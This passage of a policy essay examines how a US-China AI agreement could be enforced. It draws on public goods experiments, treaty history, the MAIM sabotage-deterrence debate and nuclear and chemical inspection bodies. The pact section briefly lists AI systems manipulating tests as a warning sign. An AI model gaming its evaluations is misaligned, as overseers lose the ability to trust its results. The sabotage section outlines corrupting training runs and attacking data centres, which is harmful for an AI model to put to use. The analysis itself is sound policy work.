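Punishment increased giving in eleven of the sixteen cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. Students punished free-riders in all sixteen, and the cities differed only slightly in how harshly they did it. The cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, Herrmann and colleagues' term for punishing someone who gave at least as much as the punisher. People gave less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

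Revenge probably explains much of this. Free-riders could not see who had punished them, but they could guess that it was one of the generous players. Across all the cities, people did more antisocial punishing after being punished in the previous round. Free-riders then had less reason to start giving, since giving would not protect them from punishment.

Antisocial punishment was milder in countries where people strongly disapprove of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and in countries with a stronger rule of law. This is a correlation across sixteen groups of students, so it can't show that norms or laws caused the difference. But it suggests that if an AI agreement let parties punish each other for any reason, a government that inspectors had caught hiding a training run might penalise the country that reported it, and other countries would learn not to report violations.

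### Does punishment need trust?

Punishment might increase cooperation most where trust is low, because people there won't cooperate without it, or where trust is high, because people there accept it as a fair defence of a shared rule. Balliet and Van Lange (2013) compared these predictions in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* by combining 83 results from 7,361 people in 18 countries. On average, punishment raised giving by 0.77 standard deviations (a measure of how much giving varied), or 0.57 after a correction for disappointing results that researchers may not have published.

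Punishment increased cooperation more in countries where more survey respondents said that most people can be trusted. This remained true after Balliet and Van Lange allowed for national wealth, democracy and differences between the experiments. They suspect that trust and punishment reinforce each other, because people who trust a punisher's motives are more likely to feel guilty than angry, and effective punishment then gives everyone better reason to trust.

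Trust alone explained only 11% of the variation between results, and some countries did not fit the pattern. Saudi Arabia had one of the highest trust scores, but punishment slightly reduced giving there. Israel's trust score was below average, yet punishment had an effect of 1.03. Twelve of the 18 countries contributed only one result each. Fifteen of the 83 results came from Herrmann and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent.

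The way researchers ran the game also matters. The average effect of punishment in Russia was only 0.03, but six of the seven Russian results came from one-round games, where punishment has no time to change behaviour. In the one Russian experiment with ten rounds, the effect was 0.39. However, the number of rounds does not fully explain the differences between countries. When the same researchers ran one-round games in Switzerland and Russia, the effect was about 0.3 in Switzerland and slightly below zero in Russia.

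The effect was 1.23 in China, based on one result, and averaged 0.81 in the United States, based on fifteen. The people in these experiments were punishing others in their own country, so the figures are not evidence that the Chinese or US government would accept a penalty from the other. The survey question was also about "most people", whereas an AI agreement depends on how each party judges one particular rival.

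### When punishment costs more than it brings

Punishment can lead people to give more and still leave them poorer, because it costs both the punisher and the target money. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, measured its effects on giving and earnings with 7,100 online participants. They varied fourteen features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk. They then compared games that differed only in whether players could punish each other.

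In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised average giving from 73% to 80% of players' money. But it lowered their average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what they earn if nobody gives anything and 1 is what they earn if everybody gives everything. In a second wave with new combinations of features, earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference that might be due to chance. The effect varied widely in the second wave, from a 44% drop in earnings in the worst case to a 29% rise in the best.

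The best predictor of how well punishment would work was whether players could use a chat window, which was more than three times as informative as any other feature. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking helps players agree on what they expect of each other and on whom to punish, which makes arbitrary punishment and revenge less likely. Playing more rounds also helped, but only when players could talk. Governments can therefore also use the hotlines and regular dialogues between them to settle what counts as a breach before anyone has to punish one.

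How much punishing cost the punisher and how much it took from the person punished hardly helped to predict the outcome. This suggests that the size of a fine, which negotiators might spend months arguing over, could matter less than other parts of the agreement. The result is not conclusive. Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical model may have missed a real effect, and players in the games could see exactly what the others had given.

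The researchers asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results of the second wave. On average, neither group did much better than guessing the same middling outcome every time. The statistical model, trained on the first wave, explained about half of the variation. Experts on cooperation may therefore be poor judges of whether particular AI penalties will work, so the parties should rehearse the rules before relying on them.

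### Trust after the penalties end

Penalties can also affect what people believe about each other. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan reported two experiments in 2002 in which people repeatedly decided whether to rely on a partner. Some pairs had a binding contract that made the partner cooperate, and others had a non-binding one that the partner was free to break. When the researchers took the binding contracts away, trust dropped sharply. People whose partners had kept a non-binding contract went on trusting them. Malhotra and Murnighan argued that people attributed their partner's good behaviour to the contract if it was binding, and to the partner if it wasn't.

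In 2006, Laetitia Mulder and three colleagues found something similar with fines. Once a fine for not cooperating was removed, students who had played under it trusted the other players less than students who had never faced a fine. In another experiment, players whose trust was high to begin with also cooperated less if they had previously played under a fine.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a party puts the chance that its rival is benign at 0.4. Without penalties, a benign rival would cooperate 90% of the time and a hostile one 30%. If the party then sees its rival cooperate, its trust rises to

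0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.67

With heavy penalties, suppose a benign rival would cooperate 95% of the time and a hostile one 90%. Seeing cooperation now raises trust only to

0.4 × 0.95 / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.41

In the stag hunt, a benign party needed trust of 0.5 to cooperate without penalties. If the penalties ended, this party would stop cooperating, even though its rival had behaved perfectly.

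This explains why penalties can prevent trust from growing, but not why trust would fall below its starting point. For trust to fall that far, the penalty itself has to worsen people's opinion of each other. Someone who learns that a group needs fines may conclude that its members are more selfish than they seemed. This effect should be weaker between the United States and China, since each already suspects the other of wanting to cheat and so has less trust to lose.

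This matters mainly when an agreement has an end date, as New START did, because assurance can take the place of trust while the penalties last. After years of compliance under threat, each party may know little more about the other's motives than it did at the beginning. Leaving some steps voluntary could reduce the problem. A voluntary step that requires sacrifice, such as opening an extra data centre to inspectors, would reveal more about a government's intentions than meeting every obligation.

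### Who holds the power to punish

Yamagishi found that distrustful people support penalties most, while Balliet and Van Lange found that penalties work best among people who trust each other. Both findings can be true because people may want a penalty but not use it well. The experiments also used different kinds of penalty. In Yamagishi's game, players paid into a fund and a fixed rule fined whoever had given least, so nobody could use the penalty to take revenge on a generous player. Balliet and Van Lange included only experiments in which players chose their own targets, and left out penalties that a central authority imposed.

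Their finding may therefore apply mainly to penalties that players impose on each other. If low trust makes these penalties less effective because people suspect the punisher and take revenge, a fixed rule should need less trust to work. Herrmann and colleagues similarly suggest that revenge is one reason modern societies leave punishment to the state. The studies did not test this explanation directly, and they differed in other ways, such as the countries they covered. Still, the explanation suggests that rivals in AI would do better to agree in advance which breaches lead to which penalties than to let each party respond as it sees fit.

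A fixed rule does not remove the need for trust entirely. In the laboratory, a computer took the money from players automatically, but no computer can take chips from China or the United States. Somebody has to decide whether a breach has happened, and the parties have to accept that decision.

### From students to governments and companies

The people in these experiments decided alone, with small sums that the researchers had given them. An official who accepts a penalty has to defend it to political leaders or voters, and a chief executive to shareholders. This might make them more careful than students, or more determined not to back down. Penalties also have to be larger when cheating is harder to notice or more profitable. In the four-player game, taking 12 units from a free-rider cancels the gain because the other players always notice. If they noticed only a quarter of the time, they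 would have to take 48, more than the 44 the free-rider has. A hidden training run may be harder to notice than a missing contribution and worth far more to whoever completes it.

If half a dozen AI companies share an agreement, each may hope that another will punish a rival that breaks it. Two governments don't have this problem, because if one cheats, only the other can respond. But the cheater then knows who punished it. In most of the experiments, players could not identify their punisher, which made it harder to retaliate.

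One of the experiments that Balliet and Van Lange combined, published by Nikos Nikiforakis in 2008, let players retaliate against whoever had punished them. They retaliated after about a quarter of punishments. Players became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they would have without any punishment. This may be the most relevant result for the United States and China, since each can respond to a penalty by imposing tariffs or export controls, or by denying access to inspectors.

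Companies in the same country are more like the students in Boston or Zurich. They deal with each other repeatedly, and courts can restrain them from taking revenge. If they signed an enforceable contract, a court could also decide whether a company had broken it, so a company that reported a breach would not have to impose the penalty itself.

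## Getting parties to join and answering a breach

No court can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI, so an agreement between them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by keeping it than by breaking or leaving it. Reciprocity can stop members from cheating, but it does nothing about a party that never joins. That party can enjoy the safety that others' restraint brings without restraining itself, and it has no need to hide what it is doing.

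### Why only three of ten would join

The economist Scott Barrett worked out the consequences in the 1990s while studying environmental treaties. Suppose ten parties could each limit a dangerous kind of AI development. Each party that does so loses 5 and gives every party, including itself, a benefit of 2. A party that acted alone would have a net loss of 3, so nobody acts. If all ten acted, each would have a net gain of 20 − 5 = 15.

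Suppose k parties form an agreement and restrain themselves only if this leaves them better off as a group. When they do, each member gets 2k − 5 and each outsider gets 2k.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 by restraining, so they stop and get 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 | – |

Three is the only stable number of members. If one of the three left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and the payoff of the one that left would fall from 1 to 0. No member therefore wants to leave. An outsider that joined would see its payoff fall from 6 to 3, so no outsider wants to join. The seven outsiders end up with 6 each and the three members with 1 each, although all ten could have had 15 each. Every party would rather be an outsider than a member, so each may wait for others to sign first.

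A second discouraging result of Barrett's model is that large agreements form only when there is little to gain. If restraint gave every party 0.6 instead of 2, nine of the ten would join, but each member would be only 0.4 better off than with no agreement.

### When only two parties matter

With the original numbers, two parties could not make an agreement, because each would get −1. But if only the United States and China could build the most dangerous systems, each one's restraint would be worth more. Suppose it is worth 4 to both. If both restrain themselves, each gets 8 − 5 = 3. If one openly left, the other would get 4 − 5 = −1 by continuing to restrain itself, so it would stop too, and both would get 0. Neither would want to leave, because it would lose its 3 and have no larger group to free-ride on.

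A party that cheated in secret would get a payoff of 4 for as long as the other kept restraining itself. With two parties, the main problem therefore becomes detecting cheating rather than getting the parties to join. Under the repeated-game condition, the agreement holds if there is at least a 25% chance that the parties will still be dealing with each other when the cheating is discovered.

A newcomer could bring back the participation problem. If a third country learned to build the same systems, and its restraint was also worth 4 to each country, it would get 8 by staying outside and 12 − 5 = 7 by joining. Half a dozen rival AI companies face the same problem, although a government can solve it for companies in its own country by passing a law.

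### Making membership worth more

In the ten-party example, an outsider loses 3 by joining, so a members-only benefit worth more than 3 would lead everyone to join. The benefit may also grow with the membership. If members trade certain goods only with each other, and each trading partner is worth 0.5, an outsider gains by joining once there are more than six members. Such an agreement could stop growing at three members or spread to all ten parties, depending on how many joined at the start.

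The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to encourage countries to join. Members had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. The trade rules probably helped, because a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. But companies were also developing substitutes, and the United States expected to gain from cutting its own use even if others did nothing.

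An AI agreement could reserve advanced chips, access to leading models or entry to large markets for its members. China showed its interest in chips at the first government talks on AI in 2024, where its delegates quickly turned the conversation from runaway AI to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But extra chips would make cheating more rewarding, so members might have to keep them in data centres that inspectors could visit. The United States has instead restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise keeping export controls and access to American models out of the talks. This would make a first meeting easier but rule out the rewards China seems to want most.

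Side payments help when one party would lose more from restraint than another. Suppose an agreement would bring the United States and China benefits of 8 each, but the United States leads and would lose 9 by restraining itself, while China would lose 5. The United States would end up 1 worse off and China 3 better off. If China made a concession worth 2, perhaps on trade, both would gain 1. If the United States would lose 12 instead, it would need a concession worth at least 4, which is more than China's gain of 3.

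Four countries made a bargain of this kind in 1911 to save the North Pacific fur seal. Canada and Japan hunted seals at sea, which was killing off the herds that bred on American and Russian islands. The United States and Russia gave Canada and Japan 15% each of the skins taken on land, and in return Canada and Japan stopped hunting at sea. The main American herd grew roughly tenfold in three decades. The skins given to Canada and Japan came from the larger harvest that the treaty made possible. A shared limit on AI might not produce a surplus as easy to divide.

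Parties can also agree that nothing takes effect until certain countries have joined. If an agreement needs all ten parties, each gains 15 if they all join and 0 if any stays out, so each should join. But nine parties would gain 13 each by going ahead without the tenth, so the tenth may stay out, expecting them to do that. The negotiators of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests named 44 countries that had to ratify it. This gave each of them a veto, and three decades later the treaty is still not in force. A US-China agreement would lose nothing by naming both countries, since it would be useless if either stayed out.

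Short renewable terms reduce what a party can lose by trusting the wrong partner. In 2013 Iran and six powers agreed to limit Iran's nuclear work for six months in exchange for some sanctions relief, and they extended the deal until they completed a full agreement in 2015. In July 2022 Russia and Ukraine, while at war, accepted a 120-day arrangement for shipping grain through the Black Sea. Ships carried almost 33 million tonnes under it, but Russia used the renewals to demand concessions and left after a year. Short terms would suit AI agreements because the parties could adjust technical limits at each renewal. However, a party that expects a term to be the last has little reason to keep its promises.

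### From suspicion to withdrawal

Suspicious events will occur even under a well-designed agreement, and the parties need to know what happens next. The middle column below describes a hypothetical case in which power sensors show activity that a data centre's records do not explain. The last column follows a real dispute over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, and this one was far inland.

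| Stage | In an AI agreement | The Krasnoyarsk radar |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Inspectors record the mismatch and check their own equipment | American satellites spotted the radar in 1983 |
| Consultation | They ask privately for an explanation, with a deadline | Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space |
| Extra access | They repeat some of the work or visit the site | American congressmen visited in 1987 |
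| Finding | An agreed body decides whether a breach took place | The United States decided alone that it had |
| Graduated response | Members suspend benefits step by step | Washington refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons |
| Repair or withdrawal | The party stops the work, or another party leaves | Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and dismantled the radar |

The dispute lasted six years, but the unfinished radar was of little use to the Soviet Union in the meantime. A hidden training run could be over in months, so an AI agreement would need to get through the first three stages in days or weeks, with the inspectors' powers settled in advance.

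The process often fails at the access stage. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, and the following month North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2013 American officials privately accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, but the treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001. Russia denied the charge and deployed the missile. The two governments never agreed on what had happened, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

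A graduated response begins with a small, reversible step, such as more frequent inspections, because the finding of a breach may be wrong. But later steps must be severe enough to deter breaches. The more breaches inspectors are likely to miss, the more severe these steps must be. Laboratory experiments suggest setting the steps before any breach occurs, so that nobody can mistake a penalty for revenge.

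An agreement also needs rules for withdrawal. The ABM and INF treaties both required six months' notice. A large training run can take less than six months, so a party could give notice and finish a powerful model soon after the inspectors left. An agreement could end the departing party's benefits immediately and require monitoring to continue through the notice period.

### Whether high compliance is good news

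Governments keep most of the agreements they sign, and scholars disagree about why. In the early 1990s Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two lawyers who had served in the US government, argued that deliberate breaches are rare. In their "managerial" view, most breaches come from vague wording, from governments that cannot control their own industries, or from changes that take longer than expected. They argued that because penalties are expensive and seldom used, clearer rules, open records and technical help should achieve more.

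The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance may show only that most agreements require little. They judged an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it makes parties depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose a government that was caught cheating would lose 0.2 in reputation. That would deter it from breaking a shallow agreement to gain 0.1, but not from breaking a deep one to gain 1. Deeper cooperation therefore needs stronger enforcement, even among parties with a good record of keeping shallow agreements.

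Parties also choose which agreements to join. In 2005 the political scientist Jana von Stein re-examined evidence that an International Monetary Fund rule had changed how governments treated foreign payments. She found that much of the apparent effect came from how the governments that accepted the rule already differed from those that didn't. Similarly, the AI companies that volunteer for outside testing may be the ones that would have tested their models anyway.

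The managerial view still accounts for some breaches that penalties cannot fix. Heavier fines would not help a government that has no law obliging its companies to report, or a company that misunderstands how to count a training run split among several sites. At Krasnoyarsk, by contrast, Soviet leaders apparently knew the site was illegal and chose it because a legal one farther north would have cost more. Years of complaint achieved little until a new treaty was at stake. An AI agreement would probably face both honest and deliberate breaches. Consultation and extra access help tell them apart, since a party that has made an honest mistake has less reason to keep inspectors out.

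### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a harsher form of enforcement that needs no treaty. They expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, and think fear of sabotage could deter such bids. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which any attacker would also be destroyed.

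A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. The main red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human help. The threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections.

Critics doubt that states could tell when a rival had crossed the red line. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that monitoring chips and data centres reveals little about progress in algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a capable model that had needed much less computing power than its American rivals. A government could miss a breakthrough, or attack a data centre built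 for ordinary customers. If each side feared the other was about to strike, both would have a reason to strike first.

Sabotage may also be too weak to deter. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence, including a line that the deterring state can monitor and a threat that outweighs the prize. It notes that developers could restore an earlier copy of a damaged model, and that Stuxnet, a program that attacked Iran's nuclear plants, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Suppose the prize is worth G, the project costs c, and sabotage succeeds with probability s. A state that ignores the threat expects (1 − s)G − c, so sabotage deters it only if

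s ≥ 1 − c / G

If G is 100 and c is 5, sabotage must succeed 95% of the time. Wider attacks that reduced the state's payoff by another 20 would lower the required success rate to 75%, but they would also bring the two countries closer to war.

The red line may be unclear. In nuclear deterrence, the attack that triggers retaliation is unmistakable, but Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the line for AI is harder to identify. AI systems take over research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the arrangement works only if the important governments already believe in it, and that progress in hardware and algorithms would probably make it temporary.

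In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility and the temptation to strike early come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. They say rivals would have time to act, because most projections have recursive self-improvement taking months or years to produce superintelligence, and that large data centres are hard to hide or bury. They argue that sabotage could be useful without stopping a determined state, because even the need to defend against it would use up resources and expose that state's intentions. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines, noting that American generals have kept their nuclear response to major cyberattacks deliberately vague and that no rival has taken down the US power grid.

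Their reply on escalation has some force, since a government that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance would consider sabotage even if no one had written a theory of it. The comparison with the power grid is weaker, because everyone would notice a national blackout, but a recursion could begin inside a data centre that looked the same as before. MIRI calls the argument circular because states need inspections to see the red line but need a threat based on that line to get the inspections. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers, which outsiders can see. This rule would delay some of AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

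Threats of sabotage would also worsen the transparency-security trade-off. An inspector who learns how a data centre is powered and cooled also learns how to disable it, and under MAIM the inspector's government is openly preparing to do so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to see inside and sabotage the work. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead favours making AI systems and the industry around them more resilient, so that neither side would gain so much from striking or from reaching AGI first.

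### The case for and against a US-China pact

Wagman wants Washington and Beijing to agree in advance on when to slow down, instead of negotiating how fast AI should develop. Her warning signs could include AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and sudden increases in compute. If these showed that a dangerous capability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, the two countries would slow or pause specified work before anyone developed that capability. They would not need to agree on censorship, surveillance or military uses.

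Outsiders might notice a jump in compute, but only people with access to a laboratory could measure how much research its AI systems do or whether they manipulate tests. A laboratory could also avoid triggering the brake by testing less, so the pact would have to specify which tests to run and how often. One possible model for penalties is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, which makes foreign banks wary of them. This works without a treaty, but the task force has never listed the United States or China, so the method is untested on parties this powerful.

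Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded the security consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms control negotiators for a report titled *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. In an interview with Liron Shapira, Jeremie Harris gives two reasons: a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and nobody yet has the technology to verify Chinese compliance with confidence. The brothers expect Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a slowdown directly after an "AI Chernobyl", an AI accident that kills many people. They want the United States to prepare the means to enforce such a deal now.

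The Senate could block a formal treaty, but a president can make a political commitment without its vote, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015. The next president can leave just as easily, as Trump did in 2018, so Beijing might value such a promise less. To verify compliance, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading laboratories, where they could read internal messages, work logs and code. The inspectors would make up for missing verification technology, but both governments might consider that much access intolerable.

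Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, makes a more basic objection in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He argues that arms control requires common aims, and that Russia and China want to overturn the international order that the United States calls stable. Countries that share American aims, such as Britain, don't need arms treaties with the United States, he says. He cites Soviet and Russian cheating, and the growth of Soviet missile forces after the ABM Treaty. He is writing about nuclear weapons, but NIPP, the think tank where he works, has made the same argument about AI. NIPP claims that China wants AI arms control because it plans to cheat while American law makes American companies comply.

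Chinese officials have a similar suspicion. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that they naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Seth Center, who led the American side in the 2024 talks, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that China had sought geopolitical advantage in those talks. He thinks more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously, and that having several capable models has given China confidence. But he also thinks Beijing might treat American worries about safety as a chance to catch up.

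Trachtenberg's argument proves less than his title claims. In the two-party example, each side needs only to prefer 3 to 0, and the two can disagree about everything else. Moscow and Washington still disagreed about Europe's political order when they destroyed their intermediate-range missiles. His evidence of cheating is a good reason to demand verification, and it would be a decisive objection to Wagman's pact if China expected to gain more from a pause that only America observed than from a shared one. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* accordingly favours talks and voluntary norms but no binding commitments.

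A disaster might change these calculations, as the Harris brothers expect, but the historical evidence is mixed. Weisiger (2024) says in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that it took the Cuban missile crisis to make the danger of having no agreement vivid. He is less sure that later false alarms, such as the Soviet fear of a NATO exercise in 1983, made governments more open to arms control. A crisis can also persuade a government that brinkmanship works. Even officials who want an agreement may hesitate to propose one, because looking eager invites the other side to demand more concessions. Weisiger suggests that pressure from other countries and international organisations can help, since neither rival then has to ask first.

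## Joint inspection bodies

Nuclear inspectors do two jobs, and Panda and McKeon find that writers on AI often treat them as interchangeable. In safeguards, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit civilian plants inside a country to check that nobody has diverted material to make a bomb. In arms control verification, the parties to a treaty check whether each other's forces stay within agreed limits. This can be intrusive, as under the INF Treaty, which stationed foreign inspectors at missile plants, or remote, as with the worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear tests.

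If a proposed "IAEA for AI" had the right to enter any large data centre in the United States or China, it would need more access than either country has ever given the IAEA. Most countries under IAEA safeguards have promised never to build nuclear weapons, but these two have not, and the agency can inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. The safeguards model is a better fit for countries that host data centres but don't build leading models. A limit on American and Chinese training runs would be closer to arms control.

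Rivals can verify an arms control treaty without a joint body, as the United States and Russia did under New START, but a joint body has several advantages. Its inspectors can see secrets and report only whether a site complies. It can combine evidence that the parties would not give each other, such as one country's satellite images and another's customs records. Both sides are more likely to accept its findings than each other's accusations. Its inspections can also continue when relations worsen. IAEA inspectors kept working in Iran after the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, and confirmed that Iran was still complying at first. New START inspections, by contrast, ended for good when Russia refused to readmit American inspectors.

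### Four designs and their records

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five security arrangements, including the IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the Biological Weapons Convention. The Brazilian-Argentine nuclear agency, ABACC, is also worth comparing because its only members are two former rivals.

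| | IAEA | ABACC | OPCW | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | International, but a country can reject individual inspectors | Part-time inspectors from both countries, who check each other's plants | International, normally for seven years at most | No inspectors |
| **Access** | Declared sites, and others at short notice in countries that have agreed to this | All nuclear activities in both countries | Declared sites, and any other site if a member demands it | Only what a country offers |
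| **Data** | Mostly confidential, with reports to the board | Held by a joint secretariat | Mostly confidential, with reports to members | Voluntary reports by each country on itself |
| **Decisions** | Board of 35 countries | Commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians | Council of 41 countries | Consensus at conferences |
| **Main weakness so far** | Missed Iraq's secret programme and lost access in Iran | Has never had to handle a serious breach | Could not get the truth from Syria | Missed a huge Soviet programme |

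The IAEA is by far the busiest joint inspection body. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 sites, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That is about ten days per site, so the agency has to rely on equipment to monitor sites for the rest of the year.

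Until 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked what countries had declared. It missed Iraq's weapons programme, although some of the work took place at a site its inspectors regularly visited. Many countries have since agreed to let inspectors into other locations at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two. Inspectors used this right 183 times in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The agency still depends on tips. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations.

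Inspectors can also lose access. The IAEA withdrew its staff from Iran in June 2025, after Israel and the United States began bombing nuclear sites. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, Director General Rafael Grossi told the agency's board (IAEA, 2025). In February 2026, Iran argued that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable (IAEA, 2026). A new war began later that month. By November 2026, inspectors had regained access only to the Bushehr power plant. The agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

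Before the first strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a country needs for one bomb, and Iran had more than ten times that amount. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. Russia and China voted against putting the matter on the agenda but lost by 11 votes to two, because procedural votes can't be vetoed. Either country could still veto new sanctions. The IAEA can refuse to vouch for a country's compliance, but it can't force the country to admit inspectors.

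ABACC began work after Argentina and Brazil had both developed ways to enrich uranium outside international safeguards. Argentine and Brazilian inspectors check each other's plants. The inspectors are employees of the nuclear industry, and the agency calls them in for particular missions. The secretariat has six members from each country, and the two countries swap its top two posts every year. In 2024 the agency carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and 61 visits to check the design of plants, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). It carried out 119 inspections in 2025. Since 1994 the two countries have also been under IAEA safeguards, which makes it harder for them to agree to overlook each other's breaches.

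ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run jointly by Argentina and Brazil, has not publicly accused either country of diverting material. Its success is weaker evidence that joint inspection would work between parties that deeply distrust each other, because relations between the two countries had improved before it was created. Both had returned to civilian rule, and in 1987 and 1988 their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants. Nobody knows how ABACC's commission, which has two members from each country, would handle a serious accusation.

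The OPCW oversees the chemical weapons ban that took effect in 1997. By 2023 it had verified the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared. Its most powerful tool is the challenge inspection, which lets any member demand that inspectors visit any site in another member's territory. The target has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested one, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

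A government may hesitate to demand an inspection because doing so could expose its intelligence sources, and the target might respond with a demand of its own. The government will also be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. Suppose a successful inspection would benefit it by 1 unit and an unsuccessful one would harm it by 3. It should then ask only if it thinks there is at least a 75% chance that inspectors will find a violation. The IAEA can similarly seek a special inspection if a country's information is inadequate, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation. The IAEA has hardly used this power since North Korea refused it access in 1993.

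OPCW members have instead asked for less accusatory missions. In 2025 Ukraine requested its third visit to investigate toxic chemicals near the front line. Two laboratories separately found that samples Ukraine had collected contained CS, a riot control gas that armies may not use in war. The inspectors gave their report to Ukraine, which asked the OPCW to send it to all members. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025) describes this case and the body's worst difficulty, in Syria. Syria joined in 2013 and declared an arsenal, but the OPCW has no doubt that the Assad government continuously tried to mislead it about the rest.

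Inspectors can tell that a declaration is incomplete much more easily than they can find what is missing. In Syria, they knew the government's declaration was incomplete, but they made much more progress after that government fell in December 2024. In August 2025, its former weapons experts told them about a site with undeclared items. Poor security delayed the visit until 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, relies on countries to report on themselves and to settle suspicions by talking. The Soviet Union joined but secretly built a large weapons programme, which defectors revealed. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, partly to protect companies' secrets. Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential for an AI agreement. The comparison with chemical weapons supports this, but less strongly than it seems to,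 because biological weapons are also harder to find than chemical stockpiles. The same equipment can make vaccines, so inspectors might have missed the Soviet programme.

### Who should inspect

Each country has its own experts on ABACC's staff, which reduces the fear that inspectors will favour the other side. But this also sends a rival's engineers into sensitive plants. That would be a bigger problem in AI, where an inspector from a competing laboratory might recognise a valuable technique at a glance and would probably remember it.

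Neutral inspectors reduce each side's fear of being spied on by its rival, but there may not be enough of them. Most people who have managed very large training runs work for a few companies, mainly in the United States and China. Each government may also suspect that a neutral country favours the other. IAEA members can protect themselves by rejecting individual inspectors, but this power can be abused. In 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. An AI agreement could limit each side to a few rejections a year, enough to keep out a suspected spy but not every expert.

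The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, which stops officials from becoming entrenched but also means it loses experience. It has had trouble keeping the right mix of skills, and in November 2024 its members allowed it to rehire former inspectors.

### Who decides where inspectors go

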